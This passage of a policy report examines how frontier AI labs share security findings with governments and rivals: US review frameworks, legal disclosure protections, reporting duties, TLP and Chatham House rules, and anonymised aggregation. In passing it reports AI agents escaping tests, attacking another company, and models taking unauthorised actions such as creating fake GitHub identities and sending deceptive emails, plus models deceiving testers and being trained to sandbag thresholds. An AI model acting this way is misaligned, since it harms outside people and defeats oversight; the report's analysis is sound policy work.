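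Under the voluntary framework that goes with the benchmark, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The conditions of access must cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the risk of misuse by insiders. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The order explicitly does not authorise the government to require a licence for releasing models.

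The companies agreed to a version of the framework at the White House on 4 August. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) compiled its known terms from sources and other press reports. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies run the review and want models as close to launch as possible, which makes the results more relevant but leaves the lab less time to act on them.

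Under the reported security rules, the government would keep submitted models in high-security facilities, log all access and limit employees' access, apparently including that of the lab's own staff. This would reduce the risk of theft or an accident during the review, but it could also stop the lab's safety researchers from looking for further problems during that time.

The choice of the NSA is controversial. It has some of the government's best technical staff, but it is also an intelligence agency, and its director commands the military's cyber forces. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations, whereas the order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. Because the NSA breaks into foreign computers, a lab might reasonably wonder whether it would want to use a new hacking ability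 as well as defend against it. Nothing public shows that the NSA has used a lab's finding this way.

### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Nolan's source said that only a few companies were present when officials discussed it, so most of the industry doesn't know the thresholds, the covered models or the trusted partners.

Smaller labs and developers of open-weight models worry that the framework will help the market leaders. It appears to leave out open-weight models, and some companies that make them don't know whether they could submit one. Customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. On the other hand, a small company that the framework leaves out avoids a 30-day review while trying to catch up. The omission is harder to defend on security grounds, since the framework also leaves out the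 Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most.

Critics of the secrecy disagree about what should replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to supervise frontier AI in public view and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to that effect.

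The order's design suggests the most likely reasons for secrecy, though these are not the administration's stated defence. If the government published its benchmark, foreign attackers could learn which abilities it can measure, and a lab could train its model to score just below the threshold. If it published a list of trusted partners, thieves would also learn where to find the most powerful unreleased models.

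These arguments justify keeping the tests and perhaps the partners secret, but they are much less convincing for the rest of the framework. The government could, without helping an attacker, publish the general definition of a covered model, the agencies involved, the deadlines and how companies can apply. It could also explain the rules to every developer that might need them.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

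The third route, Gold Eagle, collects reports of software flaws rather than findings about models. The June order called for this clearinghouse, and the White House launched it in mid-July, as CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) reported. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and models from different labs may find the same one. Gold Eagle is meant to remove duplicates, check that the remaining flaws are real and identify the most urgent.

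According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle then passes the flaws to software makers through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University for reporting flaws privately. This should get checked information and fixes to software makers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies more quickly. Companies still report attacks in progress through other channels.

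In the invented case, Lab A's model might have discovered an unknown flaw in the software that controls a utility's pumps. Lab A could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, and the software's maker could repair it without learning which model found it. Gold Eagle isn't the place to report the model's score on the test attack. If the model succeeded by combining ordinary weaknesses, such as an old password and a careless employee, Gold Eagle might have nothing to repair.

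In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Staffing may be part of the difficulty, since the cybersecurity agency, which handles many of the reports, had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon.

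### The planned AI-ISAC and the end of CIPAC

Companies in one sector use an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) to share information about security threats with each other and with government. Banks and water utilities have long had them. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

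Progress has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen of the cybersecurity agency called the proposed AI-ISAC "a pre-decisional memo" and gave no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and feared that the industry would set up a parallel group if the government designed the center badly. His caution was sensible because the Frontier Model Forum already does some of this work, though an AI-ISAC could also warn hospitals and utilities.

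The government has also lost a forum for confidential group discussions. Federal law generally requires committees that advise an agency to meet in public and open their records. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), created in 2006, was exempt, so companies and officials could discuss weaknesses in private. The Department of Homeland Security ended the council in March 2025.

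A lab can still tell an official about a finding without CIPAC, because a report from one company doesn't count as committee advice. Losing the council matters more when several labs and utilities want to meet officials together and recommend a response. In February the cybersecurity agency was developing a replacement, with working groups on particular topics and places for companies that had no clear role in the old council. AI labs would be obvious candidates for those places.

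### What a lab fears after handing over a finding

A lab loses some control over a finding once an agency has it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including journalists and rival companies, can ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab should therefore get that promise in writing and mark its documents as confidential.

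The exemption probably covers a description of how a safeguard works, as a trade secret. It may not cover a report that a model deceived its testers, which is embarrassing but not necessarily commercial. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), a federal appeals court held that information does not become commercial merely because its release could hurt a business. If Lab A submits a report about Lab B, Lab B might not be warned before the report is released, because agencies normally warn the company that submitted the document.

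The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers stronger protection for what it calls protected critical infrastructure information. If a company voluntarily submits information about the security of infrastructure and asks for protection, the government can't release it under federal or state disclosure laws. Nobody can use a submission made in good faith directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who discloses the information without permission can go to prison. Lab A's test of an attack on a water utility might well qualify, but the lab would have to submit it to the Department of Homeland Security's programme, not just to CAISI. A result about biological weapons would be much less likely to qualify.

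It is harder to keep a finding from regulators than from journalists. CAISI doesn't regulate the labs, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which does. In June 2026 the department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a specific frontier model, according to Horizon. There is no evidence that a CAISI test led to this decision. Still, a lab that tells CAISI about a dangerous capability must consider what the rest of the department could do with the information. Confidentiality terms can limit this only if they restrict how agencies use a finding as well as who may read it.

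Sharing findings between agencies can be useful, because CAISI may need a biologist from one department and a hacking specialist from another. But it can also bring a finding to officials who are in conflict with the lab. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. A written list of permitted recipients would help Anthropic more than a general promise of confidentiality.

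Leaks are the hardest risk to control by law. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authority, but a prosecution can't make the information secret again. Staff also move between labs and government. CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials forced him out after four days, reportedly because they worried about his ties to Anthropic. A lab could worry, conversely, that an official who has read its findings will later join a rival. Limiting the number of readers and logging their access, as the August framework reportedly does, probably protects findings better than the threat of punishment.

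No disclosure exemption keeps a finding from Congress, and the Freedom of Information Act expressly gives agencies no right to withhold information from it. OpenAI's messages were published at an Australian senator's request, and something similar could happen in the United States.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) addresses more of these fears than any other American law. It lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with other companies or the government for a cybersecurity purpose. An indicator might be the address of a computer that attackers use, and a defensive measure might be a rule that blocks that address.

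Such information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. *Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) adds that sharing it with the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege (the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice). The Act does not guarantee that privilege survives when one company shares with another. It also contains an antitrust exemption for such exchanges.

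The Act also bars any government from using a shared indicator to start an enforcement action against the company that shared it, with some exceptions, according to *Congress Authorizes Cybersecurity Information Sharing And Other Cybersecurity Measures*. One exception, in the U.S. Code, lets indicators inform new regulations for information systems. A lab that avoids a fine for a weakness it reported could therefore still face a new rule because of it.

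Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over the act of sharing, but Hugging Face, for instance, could still sue OpenAI over the break-in itself. For information sent to the government, this protection generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's system. Information emailed to CAISI would keep several of the other protections but probably not this one.

Another gap is that the government may use shared indicators to investigate some crimes, including computer hacking. The June order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would normally have to show intent, so they are unlikely to bring a case over an agent's accidental escape, but a lab's lawyer would want to consider that possibility before the lab reported an escape.

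The Act was also designed to spread information. The U.S. Code lists seven federal recipients, including the Commerce, Defense, Justice and Treasury departments. Sharing this widely makes sense for the address of an attacker's computer, which every defender should block, but the Act is the wrong law for a finding that a lab wants only three specialists to see.

Companies also can't be sure that the Act will last. Congress gave it ten years, and it lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November until the end of January, then extended it to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill extended it again, to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). President Trump signed that bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

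The Act was still in force in early December but was due to expire within days. Section 1706 of the House's defence bill would renew it until 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in support, MeriTalk reported. The renewal depends on the same unfinished bill as the antitrust exemption. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a government funding package that might include the defence bill, as Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*.

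If the Act lapses again, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but not anything they share afterwards. A lab deciding in early December whether to report a new attack would therefore have a good reason to do so before the 11th. But because Congress renews the Act for only a few months at a time, labs have much less reason to build a permanent reporting system that depends on it.

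### Whether a dangerous-capability result is a "cyber threat indicator"

Even a permanent Act would cover only part of what labs discover. The definition in the U.S. Code (2017) includes information needed to describe a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control or the harm an incident could cause. It also has a catch-all for other features of a cybersecurity threat. All of these concern threats to computers or the information on them. The table applies the definition to several findings, but its entries are interpretations of a text that Congress wrote years before labs had such findings to report.

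| Finding | Is it an indicator? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown flaw in pump-control software | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
| The steps an escaped agent used to enter a company's computers | Yes | They show how to exploit a vulnerability |
| A jailbreak that makes an agent hand over a customer's files | Probably | It defeats a control that protects information |
| A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus | Doubtful | The safeguard protects people's health, not a computer |
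| A score showing that a model completed most of a test attack | Doubtful | It measures an ability without identifying a flaw or an attack |
| Evidence that a model can help design a biological weapon | No | The threat isn't to a computer |

The score matters most to Lab A, but it is doubtful that the law protects it. The law defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may harm a computer system without authorisation, and Lab A's testers attacked a simulated system with permission. Until someone misuses the model, there may be no action for the score to describe. Lab A's lawyers could still make a respectable argument that a public model able to attack water utilities is a feature of a threat, since attackers can already use it.

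Lab A could split its report, sending the software flaws and the model's methods through the Homeland Security system as indicators and giving CAISI the score under a confidentiality agreement. This would protect most of the technical details, but the conclusion officials most need, that a public model can carry out most of the attack, would have the weaker protection.

Section 1706 would add a definition of AI to the Act and update the government's procedures for sharing, but a capability still might not count as an indicator. Congress could settle this by adding test results on specified dangers to the list. The Homeland Security system would then be a poor way to send them, because it was built to pass threat data quickly to many recipients, and a result on biological weapons should probably go to far fewer people.

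### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act requires the same of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice explains how they can comply.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement of the AI Act's duties from August 2026 |
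| Trigger | Mainly deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Similar to California's | Serious incidents, including major disruption of infrastructure, serious security breaches and deaths |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
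| Confidentiality | Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law | The state's public records law has an exemption for trade secrets | The AI Act binds officials to confidentiality |

None of these duties would clearly require Lab A to report Lab B's model, because nobody has been harmed and the model isn't Lab A's. SB 53 comes closest to covering Lab A's own results, since it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models in-house. The state would learn something about Lab A's unreleased model from these summaries, but it wouldn't learn about Lab B's public model.

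The triggers also exclude many of the events that caused alarm in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so under SB 53 OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each part of that condition. The EU code is broader because it also covers serious security breaches, and it requires a first report on these within five days.

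A general federal duty to report cyber incidents is also expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would require companies in 16 sectors to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. The rule would probably cover most frontier labs, because information technology is one of the sectors. But it concerns attacks that a company suffers, so Hugging Face would have had a clearer duty to report in July than OpenAI.

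President Trump's AI task force is considering rules aimed more directly at the labs. On 12 November, it discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also discussed how to let infrastructure companies disclose attacks without fearing legal consequences.

### Whether duties discourage voluntary sharing

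A duty to report could discourage voluntary sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Suppose a researcher tells CAISI on 1 March that a model may have deceived its monitors, and the lab decides on 25 March that this was a reportable incident. The 1 March message now looks like evidence that the lab already knew about the incident and missed its deadline. The lab's lawyers might then ask to approve every message to CAISI, and some early warnings would arrive late or never.

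Voluntary sharing tends to stop when it is most needed, because a lab has much more to lose by admitting a serious breach than by reporting a minor jailbreak. CNA noted that some of the labs' late disclosures in 2026 came only after independent researchers had found the breaches. A voluntary channel gives officials no way to demand a report that a lab withholds.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because labs' reluctance to report comes mostly from what the government may do with a report. The 2022 Act exempts mandatory reports from disclosure laws and stops regulators from basing enforcement solely on them, which is close to the protection the 2015 Act gives companies that share information voluntarily. A law on AI incidents could do the same, and could add that an early voluntary warning doesn't trigger the deadline for a mandatory report. Labs would still dislike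 the duty to report, but they would lose little by warning the government early.

Barring regulators from acting on what a company reports may let the company escape punishment for real carelessness. A reasonable compromise would let regulators use evidence they find independently and punish a lab that hides an incident. The American state laws are too new to show whether the duties they impose have reduced voluntary sharing about AI, so for now the Forum's prediction is based mainly on how lawyers usually behave.

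### Access in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, also relies on voluntary access because it has no legal power to demand a model. It tests models before and after release, and in late 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with CAISI's predecessor. Labs also get feedback in return for access. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

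British disclosure law is similar to American law but leaves more to officials' judgement. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 protects information given to the government in confidence. It also has an exemption for commercial interests, but officials must weigh those against the public interest in release. A lab that shares the same finding with both governments needs to check both laws, because someone could obtain a document through a British request that an American agency would withhold.

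The British institute is not an intelligence agency, so its access avoids part of the dispute over the NSA. But a different risk emerged in July 2026, when the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important safeguards against hacking switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there.

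The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it began building new network controls and real-time monitoring. It named both models, although it anonymises models in some of its publications. Labs usually worry about what a government will do with their findings, but after July they also had reason to ask how safely it would run their models.

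## Rules on who may repeat what, and about whom

A lab that passes a finding to a rival or an official needs to agree with the recipient on what the recipient may repeat. Calling the conversation "confidential" doesn't settle much, because a rule can protect any of four things:

- the speaker, who passes on the finding
- the speaker's employer
- the lab that the finding is about
- the content of the finding

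Suppose an engineer from Lab A tells a private meeting that Lab B's public model completed most stages of a test attack on a water utility. Everyone present promises not to reveal who spoke. The next day, one of the listeners tells a journalist that Lab B's model can attack water systems. He has kept his promise, since he mentioned neither the engineer nor Lab A, but Lab B is now in the news and attackers know which model to try.

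The engineer may not stay anonymous for long either. Few organisations could run such a test, and Lab B might find the tester's account in its own customer records.

### The Chatham House Rule

The best-known rule of this kind is the Chatham House Rule, which the London institute of that name devised in 1927. Under the official wording on the institute's website, participants in a meeting are "free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant.

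The Rule therefore protects the engineer and Lab A, but not an organisation that people only talk about. If a Lab B employee were in the room, the other participants could not reveal that Lab B had attended, but they could still repeat what they heard about its model.

An older version of the Chatham House Rule also prohibited participants from mentioning that information came from a meeting of the institute (Chatham House, 2001). The current wording has no such ban, so a participant can say they heard something at a meeting of AI security staff on Tuesday. If only five labs sent people, outsiders can then narrow the source to those five.

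The same list of questions described the Rule's main benefit as letting people speak as individuals and express views their employers may not share. This works well for opinions. If an anonymous engineer argues that the industry tests its models too little, others can judge the argument on its merits. But to judge a test result, they need to know who ran the test and how.

Chatham House can also hold a meeting under a stricter rule, "off the record", which its *Code of conduct* defines to mean that nobody may use the information for publication. The listener who spoke to the journalist would have broken that rule, but Lab B's staff could still have repaired their model. Off the record is usually the better choice for a warning about a dangerous capability.

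The code also notes that the Rule is not designed to conflict with competition law. Labs that exchange release dates under the Rule face the same legal problem as they would without it, because every rival in the room still hears the dates.

### The four TLP labels

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) limits how far a recipient may pass information on. The sender labels a document or email, or announces the label before speaking. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the standard and published the current version, TLP 2.0, in August 2022, after security teams had used the protocol for nearly two decades. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The table shows how each label applies to a warning that Lab A sends to Lab B's head of security.

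| Label | Who may receive the information | What Lab B's head of security could do |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the original exchange | Nothing that involves telling a colleague |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Ask her engineers to repair the model |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | Also warn a utility that buys security services from Lab B |
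| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Also warn other labs and security teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish the warning |

A cautious lawyer would probably choose RED, but one person can seldom fix a model alone. Lab A should either include the engineers in the conversation or use AMBER+STRICT.

Information labelled GREEN can spread much further than the sender expects. Unless the sender defines the "community" that may receive it, recipients should assume it means everyone who works in cybersecurity. A finding about biological weapons labelled this way could circulate among thousands of network specialists without reaching any biologists.

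The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, allows government staff to pass AMBER information to national security agencies and regional governments that need it. A lab that worries about its findings reaching the NSA or the Pentagon would have to use AMBER+STRICT or add its own restriction. But a utility that receives an AMBER warning can't show it to the outside company that runs its security unless the sender agrees, and many small utilities would need that company's help. Lab A could add a sentence permitting this, and the guide includes suggested wording.

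The guide also lets recipients of AMBER+STRICT information use it to protect other organisations, as long as they don't share it. An agency could, for instance, block an attacker's address on a utility's network without explaining where it got the address.

Listeners should assume that spoken information is TLP:CLEAR if the speaker doesn't give a label, although most people would assume that a private conversation is confidential. If Lab A's engineer forgets to announce a label at a meeting that uses TLP, and the organisers have set no default, anyone present may publish what she said.

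### Comparing the two on the four protections

Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may repeat what was said but may not identify the speakers or other participants. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) limits who may receive the information but doesn't require anyone to conceal names.

| Rule | Speaker | Speaker's employer | Lab the finding is about | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House Rule | Protected | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
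| TLP:RED, AMBER+STRICT, AMBER or GREEN | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Protected up to the label's limit |
| TLP:CLEAR | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

"Indirectly" means that outsiders don't learn the names because they don't get the report. Recipients may see every name in it.

FIRST allows people to use the Traffic Light Protocol and the Chatham House Rule together. If an engineer from Lab A described an attack under the Chatham House Rule and labelled her remarks AMBER, her listeners could tell colleagues about the attack but not who had described it.

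Neither rule gives Lab B any control over a report about itself. Under TLP, the sender chooses the label and decides whether to allow wider sharing, so Lab A could mark the report CLEAR without asking Lab B. Lab A could also protect Lab B by adding a restriction, such as "do not name the developer of this model", which recipients would have to follow. An agreement between labs could add the protection that both rules lack by making that restriction the default for any finding about a member's model.

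### Session labels at the AI Security Forum

AI security specialists already use labels like these. The AI Security Forum brought about 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers to Las Vegas on 7 August 2025, alongside the hacking conference DEF CON (AI Security Forum, 2025). *Vegas Forum Schedule* (AI Security Forum, 2025), the organisers' working schedule, has a column for each speaker's privacy preferences, and most entries in it are "None".

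The strictest entry belongs to *The Path to ASL-3 at Anthropic*, a talk by Jason Clinton about the company's experience of reaching ASL-3, one of its internal safety levels. It has three labels: "Don't share", "Don't record" and "Chatham House Rules". (There is only one Rule, as Chatham House likes to point out.)

The Rule could hardly have kept this speaker anonymous, because the online schedule gives his name, subject and time. Anyone who repeated a remark about Anthropic's difficulties with ASL-3 would have made its source fairly obvious. The Rule could still have protected people who asked questions.

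The labels also leave some doubt about what the audience could repeat. "Don't share" seems to forbid what the Rule allows, but it may refer only to the recording. Another speaker with the same label explained that he did not want his recording online, though he might change his mind after the talk. A listener who saw only the labels could not have known this. Speakers often can't decide alone what others may repeat. One workshop leader's entry, for example, was "Checking with employer".

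The schedule records what speakers asked for, and there is no public evidence of how well the audience complied.

### What enforces these rules

Chatham House can discipline people who break the Rule at its own events. In serious cases it can expel a member immediately or refuse to admit a non-member again. Under its code, it takes no responsibility for breaches at events it does not host, which would include nearly every meeting between AI labs. In 2001 the institute acknowledged that, where an organisation has no sanctions, the Rule depends on "being seen as morally binding".

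TLP is not legally binding either. In October 2024 the Biden White House promised in *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* that federal agencies would follow the labels on cybersecurity information that companies share voluntarily, except where this conflicts with law or policy. Because of that exception, a RED label does not exempt a document from the Freedom of Information Act or cancel agencies' duty under the 2015 Act to share threat indicators with each other. The promise also covers only cybersecurity information, so it may not apply to a result about biological weapons.

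In practice, people mostly obey these rules because they want to keep hearing warnings, and someone who leaks won't get the next one. But as with a lab that withholds its own findings, the others can exclude a leaker only if they can identify him. If a RED finding appears in a newspaper after a meeting of five people, the four who kept quiet know that someone talked but may never learn who it was.

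Labs can make the labels legally binding by signing a contract that requires everyone to follow them. The victim of a leak could then sue, but would still have to prove who leaked. A contract also can't keep a document from a court or from Congress. Its greatest value may be that employees take a signed obligation more seriously than a coloured label.

### Publishing results without naming the models

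A body that tests models can also protect labs by publishing its findings without naming the models. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, did this in May 2024. It had tested five publicly available models in April, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), and referred to them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported that several models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Several could solve simple hacking challenges meant for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two could complete short tasks as agents. All the tested models were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

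Readers of the AI Safety Institute's results could not learn which companies had made the models or whether the institute had tested the latest versions, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out. The jailbreak result was useful even without names. Every model was easy to jailbreak, so customers of any major lab had reason to worry, and the press could run headlines such as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024). The result for agents was less useful because only two models could complete any of the agent tasks, and a company deciding how closely to supervise its AI agent could not find out whether it was using one of them.

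If a tester replaces each model's name with the same colour throughout, readers can see whether the model that knows most about biology also has the weakest safeguards. But anyone who identifies a model from one result then knows all its other results too.

In December 2025 UK AISI dropped even the colour labels from most of its results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems to show how abilities have changed. The best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, compared with just over 10 per cent in early 2024. For every system it tested, the institute had found a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request.

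This is good evidence for a government deciding how fast to prepare, but much less useful to someone choosing a model. In one comparison, an expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack that got "Model A" to answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one for "Model B", released within six months of Model A, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. It therefore knew which company had done better, but customers did not have that information when choosing between them.

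Readers can sometimes narrow down which lab made a model. The institute cites techniques from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the extra safeguards behind recent progress, so a reader might suspect that Model B came from one of them, though the report does not confirm it. Many of the report's charts also plot results by the model's original release date, which readers can compare with the labs' public announcements. The guess would be easy in a month with only one major release.

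The institute also withheld details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. This is separate from removing names, which protects the labs, and a tester can do either without the other.

Withholding names from the public does less harm when the labs themselves get the full results, as OpenAI did when the institute reported weaknesses in its safeguards, because the company then knows what to repair. Outsiders who might press it to act faster still lack that information.

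### Why anonymity is weak among a few labs

Frontier labs are hard to disguise because there are few of them. Suppose five labs share findings through a channel, which circulates a notice that one of them has seen its agents escape from a test. A reader who considers all five equally likely has a one in five chance of guessing the right one, and anything else the reader knows could improve those odds.

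| What the reader knows | Labs it could be | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only that five labs take part | 5 | 1 in 5 |
| It works for one of the five, and it wasn't that lab | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Only two of the labs have a capable enough model | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| It works for one of those two, and it wasn't that lab | 1 | Certain |

The lab's closest competitors are therefore the readers best able to identify it, and they are also the ones it most wants to hide from. A newspaper reader with no special knowledge is the least likely to guess which lab it is.

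Notices that are harmless individually can also identify a lab when read together. For example, one notice might mention that a lab offers an open-weight model, which could describe three of the five labs. A later notice about the same lab might mention a release in March, which could describe two of the five, but only one lab may fit both descriptions.

A published average can reveal a single lab's score. Suppose a channel publishes the average score on a hacking test, and it is 40 per cent for five labs. A sixth lab joins, the other five scores stay the same, and the average rises to 45 per cent. The six scores add up to 6 × 45 = 270 and the original five to 5 × 40 = 200, so the sixth lab scored 70 per cent.

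Rounding makes this calculation less exact. If the channel rounded both averages to the nearest whole number, the newcomer's score could be anywhere from about 64.5 to 75.5, which is still a useful estimate for a rival. Rounding to the nearest five points would widen the range to between 42.5 and 97.5, but it would also tell readers little about the trend, because the rise from 40 to 45 could be almost nothing or almost ten points. It would be better to wait until two or three labs had joined before publishing a new average, because readers could then work out only the newcomers' combined score.

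Another remedy is to add randomness to the answers, as in the survey method of randomised response. Each lab secretly tosses a coin before answering whether it has seen an escape. It tells the truth if the coin lands heads; otherwise it tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can treat a "yes" as proof that a lab has seen an escape, since the coin may have produced it.

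With thousands of respondents the random answers largely cancel out, but with five labs they obscure the true ones. If no lab has seen an escape, the expected number of yeses is 5 × 1/4 = 1.25. If one lab has, it is 3/4 + 4 × 1/4 = 1.75. The difference is 0.5, while chance alone typically moves the count by about one. Someone running the channel who got two yeses could not tell whether any lab had seen an escape. The aviation programmes that remove names from pilots' reports cover far more people, which makes each reporter harder to identify.

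### Adding up numbers without revealing them

Labs might be willing to publish a total but not to give their own figures to anyone, even a neutral organiser. Additive secret sharing lets them calculate the total without showing their figures to an organiser.

Suppose three labs want to know how often their agents have escaped from tests this quarter. Lab A has counted 2 escapes, Lab B none, and Lab C, a new participant, 5. They agree to do all their arithmetic modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits, so 146 becomes 46.

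Each lab splits its count into three pieces. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. It keeps one piece and privately sends one to each of the other two labs.

| | Piece for Lab A | Piece for Lab B | Piece for Lab C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A splits 2 | 41 | 87 | 74 | 2 |
| Lab B splits 0 | 15 | 60 | 25 | 0 |
| Lab C splits 5 | 90 | 48 | 67 | 5 |
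| Each lab adds the pieces it holds | 46 | 95 | 66 | 7 |

Each lab then announces only the number in the bottom row of its column. Those numbers are 46, 95 and 66, which add up to 207, or 7 modulo 100. This is the correct total, since 2 + 0 + 5 = 7.

Lab B learns nothing about Lab A's count from the 87 it receives, because the count could still be any number from 0 to 99, depending on the two pieces Lab B can't see. An organiser who collected the three announced numbers would learn only the total.

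The total, however, can reveal one lab's figure. If Labs A and B share their figures with each other, they can subtract their own 2 and 0 from 7 and find that Lab C had 5 escapes. They don't have to break the method to do this, and no method that gives an exact total could prevent it. Lab C, on its own, learns that the other two had 2 escapes between them. In a larger group, more labs would have to collude to work out another lab's figure, such as four in a group of five.

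The method also can't detect lies. If Lab C falsely enters 0, the total is 2 and nobody has a document to check. So it is a poor way to enforce a duty to report, though labs might use it to learn whether a problem is common enough to discuss.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have used a more elaborate system to pool companies' losses from cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that companies had often refused to give these figures to a third party because someone might steal or accidentally disclose them. With MIT's Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM), companies submit encrypted figures. The system calculates the results without being able to decrypt the figures, and every company must use its own secret key to help unlock the results. According to MIT News, the results pointed to areas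 of defence that deserved further analysis, such as keeping an inventory of hardware so that only authorised devices get access.

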